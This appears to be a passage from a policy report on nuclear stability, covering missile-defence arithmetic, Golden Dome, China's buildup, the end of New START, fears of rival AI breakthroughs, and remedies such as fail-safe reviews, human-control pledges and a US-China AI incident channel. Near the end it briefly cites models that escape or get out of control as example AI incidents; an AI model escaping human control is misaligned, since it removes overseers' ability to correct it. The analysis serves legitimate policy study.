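Suppose A builds a defence that stops 80 percent of arriving warheads. If A strikes first and 51 of B's missiles survive, about 10 warheads get through. If B strikes first with all 200 missiles, 40 warheads get through. The table also shows two other cases. In one, A is better at finding B's trucks and submarines, and 18 missiles survive. In the other, A's defence stops a fixed number of warheads instead of a fixed share.

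| A's defence | B's survivors | Warheads that hit A if A strikes first | Warheads that hit A if B strikes first | A's threshold, proportional damage | A's threshold, saturating damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 51 | 200 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| None | 18 | 18 | 200 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Stops 80 percent | 51 | 10 | 40 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Stops 80 percent | 18 | 4 | 40 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Stops 40 warheads | 51 | 11 | 160 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
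| Stops 40 warheads | 18 | 0 | 160 | 0 | 0 |

With proportional damage, the defence cuts A's loss by 80 percent whoever fires first. The threshold is the ratio of the two losses, so it doesn't change. With saturating damage and no defence, A would be ruined whoever fired first. With the defence, 10 warheads would destroy about a third of A if it struck first, and 40 would destroy about 80 percent if it didn't, so a much weaker suspicion would justify striking first.

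The last two rows matter because real defences can run out of interceptors. A defence that can stop 40 warheads barely helps against 200 but stops most of 51 and all of 18. It therefore lowers the threshold under either damage curve. With 18 survivors, A would expect no damage if it struck first and every interceptor worked.

A's defence also makes B more willing to launch on warning. In the earlier warning-system calculation, which assumed saturating damage, B had to be 96 percent sure of an attack before launching. With the 80 percent defence, B needs to be only 91 percent sure, because so few of its missiles would get through if it waited.

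Defences could make A more willing to wait if firing first also does A harm that interceptors cannot reduce, such as the loss of allies. If that harm equals a tenth of everything A values, the 80 percent defence raises the threshold under proportional damage from 0.36 to about 0.75, because A has much less to fear from waiting. Under saturating damage, the threshold still falls, from 0.97 to 0.55.

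To get 51 warheads through the 80 percent defence after a first strike, B would need 255 surviving warheads instead of 51. It could put about 215 more missiles on submarines at sea, or it could put five warheads on each of its existing missiles, which would probably be cheaper. The second option would give B 1,000 warheads, enough to threaten A's own silos, so A's defence could end up increasing the threat to A.

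### Golden Dome

President Trump announced Golden Dome in January 2025, the year before New START expired. The system is meant to defend against attacks on the country's leaders and "rogue" attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A defence that protected only leaders and command posts could improve stability, because a president who expected to survive would have less reason to launch on warning. But Russia and China will judge the system by how many interceptors it has and what they could stop after an American first strike.

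According to Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026), the Pentagon estimates that the Golden Dome missile shield will cost $185 billion, the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion, and officials won't say which cities it will cover. Novelly (2026) reported in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* that the programme's leader warned in August that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made funding it a priority.

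In November, Senate appropriators sharply cut a $17 billion request for Golden Dome in a draft bill. They complained that the programme relied too much on reconciliation, a procedure for passing money outside the annual spending bills (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The programme's deputy director said the same week that work was continuing with reconciliation money from fiscal 2026 (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

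Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that military leaders also expect AI to speed up the system's command and control. An interceptor in orbit would have only a few minutes to hit a missile while its engines are burning, so software would have to combine sensor data and assign interceptors faster than a staff of officers could. A mistaken interceptor launch is far less dangerous than a mistaken nuclear launch, so the case for automation is stronger here than in retaliation. But faster command and control could also make the defence more effective, and therefore more worrying to a rival.

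The first large tests of Golden Dome checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Such tests are necessary, but they can't show what share of a large attack the finished system would stop. Rivals can't put off their plans until that is known, because a new class of submarine takes a decade or more to build. They may therefore arm against the defence Trump announced even if Congress pays for a much smaller one.

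### Why China is building

At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in February 2026, chairman Roger Wicker said Xi had nearly quadrupled China's nuclear arsenal over several years. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat, said experts expected it to reach about 1,500 warheads within several more (*Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment*, 2026). Reed thought the buildup was meant to achieve parity with the United States and Russia, while Wicker thought it was meant to help China replace the United States as the leading power.

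Another explanation is that China fears for its forces. Acton wrote in 2013 that this might be an important explanation, but that too little was known about Chinese decisions to weigh it against bureaucratic pressure. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, writes that China's missile test in the Pacific in July highlighted the continuing uncertainty about its motives. Beijing may also want a larger force to discourage American intervention in a war over Taiwan.

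China accepted vulnerability for so long that vulnerability alone can't explain why it began expanding its nuclear force quickly when it did. American missile defences and precise conventional weapons may have convinced Beijing that a small force was no longer enough. China also became much richer and more ambitious over the same years. The build-up was already under way when Golden Dome was announced in 2025, so Golden Dome can't have started it, though it may prolong it.

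Satellite pictures had revealed about 300 new missile silos in China by 2021. China may have built them to protect its ability to retaliate, but a government that wanted parity or a larger first-strike force might dig the same silos. In the example, if B had 300 silos instead of 100 and A still had only 200 warheads to fire at them, A would have to spread its warheads, and 140 silo missiles would survive instead of four. But if A responded by assigning 600 warheads, only 12 would survive, and B would have spent a great deal and restarted the arms race.

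An assessor can predict different behaviour from each motive. If China mainly fears losing its forces, it should concentrate on making them survivable and become more willing to stop building as American defences and targeting become less threatening. If it wants parity, it should keep building towards American numbers even after its forces are secure. The Soviet case suggests that a build-up could begin out of fear and continue for the sake of parity.

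### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia stopped implementing the treaty in February 2023, and it expired in February 2026. Reed told the Senate Armed Services Committee that, for the first time in 54 years, the two countries would have no binding limits on their nuclear forces.

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, testified that American monitoring had confirmed that Russia was still within the treaty's limits. She feared that Russia could quickly "upload", or add warheads to missiles it already had. She wanted both sides to keep the limits for another year so that Washington would not face a Russian upload while preparing for China's build-up. Timothy Morrison, a White House official in Trump's first term, welcomed the expiry as a chance to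 start arms control afresh.

Neither side has accepted binding limits since. In March, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it was unclear whether the Trump administration would add warheads or equip more bombers to carry nuclear weapons. Russia backed a freeze at the old ceilings in May but was still resisting nuclear talks in August. The November agreement with China provided only for a dialogue on nuclear risks. France, which New START never covered, announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal.

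Uploading is hard to judge from outside because a missile can look the same however many warheads it carries. If B's 200 missiles could each hold three warheads, A would have to plan for 200 to 600 warheads. Fear of the higher number might lead A to add warheads even if B had added none. Inspections used to reduce this uncertainty. Satellites are less help because they can count silos and submarines much more easily than the warheads inside them.

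The United States might upload warheads for reasons other than fear of a first strike. Perry World House attributes American reluctance to extend the limits partly to doubts that the arsenal is large enough to deal with China's build-up. More warheads would let planners target more Chinese silos, but would do little to make American submarines harder to find. The extra warheads could also reach Russian silos, so adding them in response to China might start a Russian build-up.

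### Fear of what a rival's AI might invent

All these build-ups respond to weapons that exist or that a government plans to build. Some researchers now argue that states could arm, or even attack, because they fear what a rival's AI might invent. These researchers mainly mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable people at most mental tasks, and later systems that would far surpass human abilities.

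*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), by researchers associated with the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, makes the best case for arming early. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late this century. AI can advance much faster. Generous, Cook and Pruet estimate that, at the earlier rate of progress, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as AlphaFold did. AI agents could cheaply try thousands of ideas on any problem whose answer is easy to check, which may include finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles.

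A state can't replace its submarines within a year of a rival learning to find them. Generous and colleagues therefore suggest preparing a wide variety of weapons in advance, so that one breakthrough couldn't stop all of them. They admit that this could invite a "destabilizing arms race". Their argument is serious, but it also supports giving the national laboratories more money and computing power, and the Soviet record shows how suppliers can drive a build-up.

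An AI race might also give a state a reason to attack a rival preventively. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. If AI systems began improving themselves rapidly, a government that waited might lose its ability to retaliate before it could respond.

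A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows what such a government would fear. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike becomes worthwhile when the prize exceeds

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π,

where π is the chance of disarming the victim, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of trying. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth more than 910 when π is 0.1, but only about 12 when π is 0.9. An AI breakthrough that raised π this much would remove most of the protection that retaliation provides.

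The paper contrasts this with an AGI race, where it assumes the winner dominates completely and the loser has no second strike. That assumption is doubtful if the loser still has nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) asks whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence. If deterrence held, the first country to build AGI could not simply impose its will on nuclear rivals.

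James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that it probably would not. He notes that a disarming strike needs thousands of steps to work at once and that no attacker could test it realistically. The defender has many responses, such as decoys or missiles that change course. It could put missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarines couldn't follow. It might also hide nuclear devices in the rival's territory, which would defeat even a perfect missile defence but create new dangers.

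Fearon also cites a claim that no computer could combine the sensor data well enough for a fully successful strike, but an attacker might settle for an approximate answer. The stronger argument is that after designing a weapon, the attacker still has to build factories, make the hardware and train crews, which gives the defender time too. That delay offers less protection against a cyberattack on command systems, though Fearon expects such damage to be temporary unless the attacker follows it with a physical strike.

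Any country's lead may also be small or short-lived. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a slightly better system may not be enough for dominance, and that a rival could catch up by stealing it. A country may also not know when its rival has crossed an important threshold. In 1949, paper filters on American aircraft picked up evidence of the first Soviet atomic test, but Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* expects no equally clear sign of superintelligence.

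These objections concern whether AI could disarm a nuclear state, but a government might act on a mistaken belief that it could. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage both make this point in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this fear would lead to war soon. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous. But Rendall and colleagues add that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that a visible burst of AI progress could make leaders willing to take that risk again.

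The choice depends on several beliefs that could change quickly. Say B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will let A disarm it, and a 20 percent chance that A would then destroy it. B's expected loss is 6 percent of everything it values. An attack on A's data centres with an even chance of success would reduce that loss by 3 percentage points. If the attack also had a 10 percent chance of causing a nuclear war that destroyed B, it would add 10 points, far more than it removed. But if B raised its two estimates to 80 and 50 percent, the attack would remove 20 points and add 10. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) focuses on how A would use its advantage, and argues that rivals may hold back if they are more confident that the United States would not trample them.

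So far, there is little sign that this fear is driving nuclear build-ups. Russia and China left AI out of their long list of threats to stability in May 2025, and China's expansion had begun years earlier. The fear seems more likely to lead to new kinds of delivery system than to a deliberate attack. An assessor could look for programmes that sponsors justify by citing future AI breakthroughs, and for official threats against data centres. A large data centre alone is weak evidence of hostile intent, because the same computers can serve businesses, scientists and weapons designers.

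## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

A government that fears losing its missiles in an attack needs forces that would survive one. If it can't tell a false alarm from a real attack, it needs better evidence or more time. If it keeps misreading a rival's drones, a hotline to the rival may be enough. Each remedy does little for the other two problems. Before a government adopts one, an analyst should write down which number or behaviour ought to change and who would be able to see the change.

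### Protecting the forces

In the example, A's better search for trucks and submarines cuts B's expected survivors from 51 to 18. B could respond by dispersing the 20 launchers in garrison or by sending the two submarines in port to sea. Dispersing the launchers would have added 14 survivors before A's improvement, but now adds only two because A finds nine launchers in ten. Sending out the submarines would have added 19 and now adds ten. Under saturating damage, sending out the submarines raises A's threshold from 0.51 to 0.67, while dispersing the trucks raises it only to 0.55.

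Submarines are an expensive remedy. Britain runs four missile submarines to keep at least one on patrol, so B could not keep all four of its own at sea for long. It would have to build more, and A might treat the new boats as a build-up. More patrols would also put more warheads on submarines that B's leaders have trouble contacting. Decoys for the trucks are cheaper and do not threaten A's forces, but they stop working once A learns to recognise them.

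B can test the result by sending its own aircraft and submarines to hunt for its patrols. If its forces are safer, B should also become calmer, for instance by scattering its trucks less often when relations worsen.

A could also reduce B's fear by keeping its hunting aircraft and ships out of the waters where B's submarines patrol. B could partly check this by watching. If that restored the submarines' original safety, B would expect 27 survivors instead of 18. But A would give up some damage limitation, and B would know that A could send the aircraft and ships back within days.

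### Waiting longer before firing

B could order its silo crews not to launch until enemy warheads have exploded on its territory. This would prevent a launch on a false alarm, but B would lose 96 silo missiles in a real attack. The order would also reduce the damage A would suffer if it struck first. Under proportional damage, A's threshold would fall from 0.74 with launch on warning to 0.26 without it. Under saturating damage, it would fall only from almost 1 to 0.87. B should therefore protect enough of its forces before slowing down its launches.

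A change in orders costs nothing, but A can't see it and B can reverse it with a telephone call. Removing the warheads and storing them elsewhere is easier to see and takes longer to undo. But in a crisis, both sides may race to put their warheads back. If A needs one day and B needs two, A has a day in which B is unusually weak. The storage site also becomes a target.

A slower posture may not last if the rival's tracking keeps improving. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) warns that fear of falling behind in AI could push a state to adopt launch on warning. B can test whether it would keep to the slower posture by running exercises in which leaders face a convincing false alarm. If the leaders repeatedly ask to launch, the new orders have not changed how they would behave.

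### Sensors that fail separately

In the earlier warning example, each of B's two sensors gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their faults are unrelated, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If a shared program causes a tenth of each sensor's false alarms, this will happen about once in 27 years. B could therefore make double false alarms a hundred times rarer by giving each sensor its own software, without buying better sensors.

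Separate software means paying for two programs and two teams of engineers, and giving up whatever a single model could learn from both sets of data. Requiring two alarms also makes it easier to miss an attack. If each sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and they fail independently, B would miss about 2 percent instead of 1. That increase matters little to a state with secure submarines, but a state that depends on launch on warning may be unwilling to accept it.

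Records of past alarms can reveal a common fault more easily than they can show that the sensors are independent. Each sensor should give three or four false alarms over ten years. If both gave one on the same day, that would be strong evidence of a common fault, because the chance of it happening by coincidence in that time is less than half a percent. But even with the shared program, B would have about a 70 percent chance of seeing no such day in ten years. Engineers should therefore feed bad data into one sensor's software and check whether the other sensor's display changes, using a separate test network to avoid another false alarm like the one in 1979.

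### Reviews of the whole nuclear system

Fail-safe reviews look for faults that nobody has thought to test for. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams defines them as comprehensive, independent and periodic. They are meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams wants every nuclear state to carry out new reviews that take AI into account.

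Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately. Williams doubts that either assumption still holds. Developers of advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models, so a useful review team needs both groups. The team also needs to examine more than command systems, because models already help with intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting.

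A review costs far less than a submarine, but it requires governments to give outsiders access to some of their most secret systems. The resulting list of weaknesses would be valuable to a spy, and a clean report might make officers trust the software too much. Reviews every few years could also miss important changes, because suppliers may replace a model several times in between. To address this, a government could require a new check whenever a supplier changes a model that feeds into nuclear work.

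A review team could test how information travels by planting a false claim in a machine-written summary during an exercise, then counting how many people passed the claim on and how many knew that a model had written it. Routine intelligence work is a sensible place to start, because the false report about the Chinese ship began there. After the repairs, the team should repeat the test with a different false claim.

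Rivals share an interest in preventing accidental launches, since one by B would kill people in A. They could share review methods without sharing findings. A would then know that B had looked for faults sensibly, but not whether B had fixed them.

### What governments have promised about human control

Promises to keep people in control are the most common remedy, and small differences in wording change what they cover. The 2022 US *Nuclear Posture Review* promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States made a similar promise that year in a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. "Informing" can include early warning and advice, but only if someone classes them as critical.

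The statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 was narrower, committing to "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). A president who gave the order would keep this commitment even if AI had written the assessment the president read and the list of options the president chose from.

Congress has considered both kinds of wording. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal money for autonomous weapons that launch nuclear weapons or select targets for them without meaningful human control, but it did not become law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which did become law, includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The statement mentions checking orders from commanders and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision,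 but it does not specifically cover warning or advice.

The newest promise is also the vaguest. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The promise covers more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "in control", and Bessent did not explain which operations count as major. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

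| Promise or law | Decision to launch | Carrying out the order | Warning and advice | Choosing targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American review, 2022 | Yes | Yes | If critical to the decision | If critical to the decision |
| French, British and American paper, 2022 | Yes | Yes | If critical to the decision | If critical to the decision |
| Bill in Congress, 2023 (not passed) | Yes | Launch by autonomous weapons | No | Yes |
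| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned | No | No |
| American defence act for fiscal 2025 | Through the need for human action | Yes | Not specifically | Not specifically |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as Bessent described it | If part of a major operation | Unclear | No | No |

Even the broadest wording allows extensive use of AI, because a person in the loop can still rely on a machine. Su and colleagues find that governments broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions it covers. Governments also use the term "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) differently. In China it refers primarily to software and applications for command systems, while the American definition includes situational awareness, planning and decision-making. If the two countries promised to keep AI out of NC3, that might restrict an American planning tool but not its Chinese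 equivalent.

Planning matters because speed can weaken human control before anyone considers a launch, as Daryl Kimball argues in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Kimball also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. The command could use them this way without breaking the promise Biden made with Xi.

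The United Nations General Assembly has tried to set a wider standard. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on military AI, with Russia and North Korea voting against. A year later it adopted another, on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and Russia and the United States voted against it. Neither resolution is binding. The American vote suggests that a government can support human control in its own statements and still reject an outside standard for its command system.

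Russia has joined none of the pledges in the table. In talks on autonomous weapons, it has long argued that existing international law is sufficient. The Shenzhen declaration by Putin, Trump and Xi, which Xinhua published in full, does not mention AI. Russia's refusal to sign doesn't prove that it plans to automate a launch. But because of Perimeter, a Russian promise would need to cover both decisions by a living president and the transfer of launch authority after leaders lose contact.

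Pledges require little of the governments that make them, so they are easy to obtain but weak evidence of a rival's intentions. An assessor should ask whether a pledge has led a government to redesign or cancel any programme. A pledge may also help officials inside a government to refuse a dangerous proposal, though outsiders would rarely hear about it. A very broad ban could do harm by excluding software that detects false alarms or reminds leaders of an innocent explanation.

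### Rules for incidents

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes military activity easier for a rival to interpret. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their warships and aircraft had harassed each other for years and sometimes collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks by pointing weapons at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

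The agreement didn't reduce the size of either navy. It needed no inspectors, because a captain could see within minutes whether the other side was obeying. American officials later credited it with making dangerous encounters less frequent, though better political relations in the early 1970s may also have helped.

Horowitz has proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. An uncrewed vessel has no captain on board to explain a sudden turn, and its owner may not know at first whether the cause was an order, a software error or a foreign hacker. States could agree on how close such vessels may come to crewed ships, how to mark them, and whom to call when one goes astray. The other side could check most of this by watching on the surface and in the air. Checking would be harder for vehicles that hunt submarines, because they need to stay hidden.

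A message alone may not settle an incident. Suppose one of A's uncrewed vehicles enters B's submarine patrol area, and B thinks it equally likely that the vehicle has a fault or is hunting B's submarines. A would report a fault after 90 percent of real faults, but would also claim one after 30 percent of deliberate intrusions. A's message should raise B's estimate of the chance of a fault from 50 to 75 percent. If A also withdraws the vehicle promptly, and would both report a fault and withdraw after 90 percent of real faults but only 10 percent of deliberate intrusions, the estimate should rise to 90 percent.

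### The American-Chinese plan of September 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two published texts differ slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council as promising it "in November 2026". The American text also uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, in place of "AI".

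Lonergan argues that these arrangements are confidence-building measures and not arms control. They don't restrain either country's AI development, and nobody can enforce or verify them. They could still help if they reduce secrecy and give officials a quick way to explain an accident.

Chinese and US officials had already held a first conversation about AI in September, during their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Trade and finance officials can do this work, but they don't run missile forces, so a nuclear incident might need a different line of communication.

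It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), appeared on 24 November with a caption that still gave November as the planned date. Bessent's description of the Shenzhen agreement on human involvement doesn't show that the exchange happened, because the leaders could have reached that agreement without a separate session on AI.

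The channel also lacks important details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. In October Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for a common definition of "major risk" and for rules on which events to report, how quickly, and what would happen to a government that failed to do so. Its examples were models that escape or get out of control. A faulty warning system or a lost military drone may not fit either government's idea of an AI incident.

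Trump and Xi could clear up some of this when they meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They have agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The separate nuclear dialogue they promised with Putin has no time frame, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

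The two governments could test the channel every month by sending an unannounced practice message and timing the reply. Stronger evidence would be a government reporting an embarrassing incident before the other side discovered it.

### Watching behaviour instead of reading code

Inspectors can count missile silos because a government can't move one overnight. Software is much harder to inspect. Suppose A has 100 command computers and has installed a banned program on five. If inspectors examine ten at random, they have a 42 percent chance of finding at least one copy. If A learns of the visit an hour ahead and deletes the program, they have almost no chance of finding it, and A can reinstall it after they leave.

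Even if A left everything in place, inspectors couldn't confirm compliance by reading the code. A machine-learning model's behaviour depends on its training and the data it receives, so inspectors might study the code for weeks without learning how the model would act in a crisis. The same model may also be able to do both permitted and forbidden work. For example, a program that plans repairs to missile trucks could help plan missile launches if its instructions were changed. A would also have good reason to refuse access, because B's experts could use what they learned to deceive or disable the system.

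Inspectors have a better chance of verifying equipment. A could build into its launch circuit a switch that no computer can operate, and show that the circuit stays open until two people turn their keys. B's inspectors could examine the wiring without seeing any software, and leave seals to reveal later changes. This would support a pledge about carrying out a launch order, but it would not reveal whether the people turning the keys were acting on a false report from a model.

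Exercises also provide evidence. If B's bombers take off 20 seconds after a simulated alarm, B can hardly claim that several officers first discussed what to do. A slow response is weaker evidence that people made the decision, since software can be programmed to delay. Rivals can also watch how much time crews spend training to work without computers, and whether command posts keep a second way of checking an alarm. None of this evidence is conclusive, but faking it for years would be expensive.

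For targeting, rivals can count the satellites and aircraft that supply the software with data. A limit on radar satellites would be far easier to verify than a limit on the model that analyzes their images, but it would be hard to negotiate because the same satellites serve ordinary military and civilian purposes. A deal between two nuclear states also wouldn't bind states without nuclear weapons, and Su and colleagues point out that AI is giving those states new ways to attack nuclear command systems.

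The table compares the remedies, assuming that governments carry them out as intended.

| Remedy | Crisis stability | Arms-race stability | What a rival can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| More submarines at sea | Better, if leaders can still reach them | Better for the owner, but new boats may prompt a rival build-up | Number of boats, but not their patrol areas |
| Decoys and better hiding for launchers | Better while they fool the attacker | Better, with little threat to the rival | Very little, by design |
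| Keeping hunters away from patrol areas | Better, but easy to reverse | Better, because the owner needs fewer new boats | Ships and aircraft, but few underwater vehicles |
| Slower launch posture | Better if most forces would survive; otherwise mixed | Little change, or worse if exposed silos prompt a build-up | Warheads in storage, but not a change in orders |
| Independent sensors | Better | Little change | Separate sites, but not separate software |
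| Fail-safe reviews | Better if repairs follow | Little change | That a review took place, but not its findings |
| Pledge on the launch decision | Slightly better | Little change | Launch switches and procedures, with access |
| Pledge that also covers warning, targeting and advice | Better, unless it bans useful checks | Better if it restrains targeting | Almost nothing directly |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Better in chance encounters | Little change | Most behaviour on the surface and in the air |
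| AI incident channel | Better if it covers military incidents | Little change | Whether the line works, but not what the other side withholds |
| Limit on radar satellites | Better if it makes launchers harder to track | Better | Number of satellites, but not how well the software reads their pictures |
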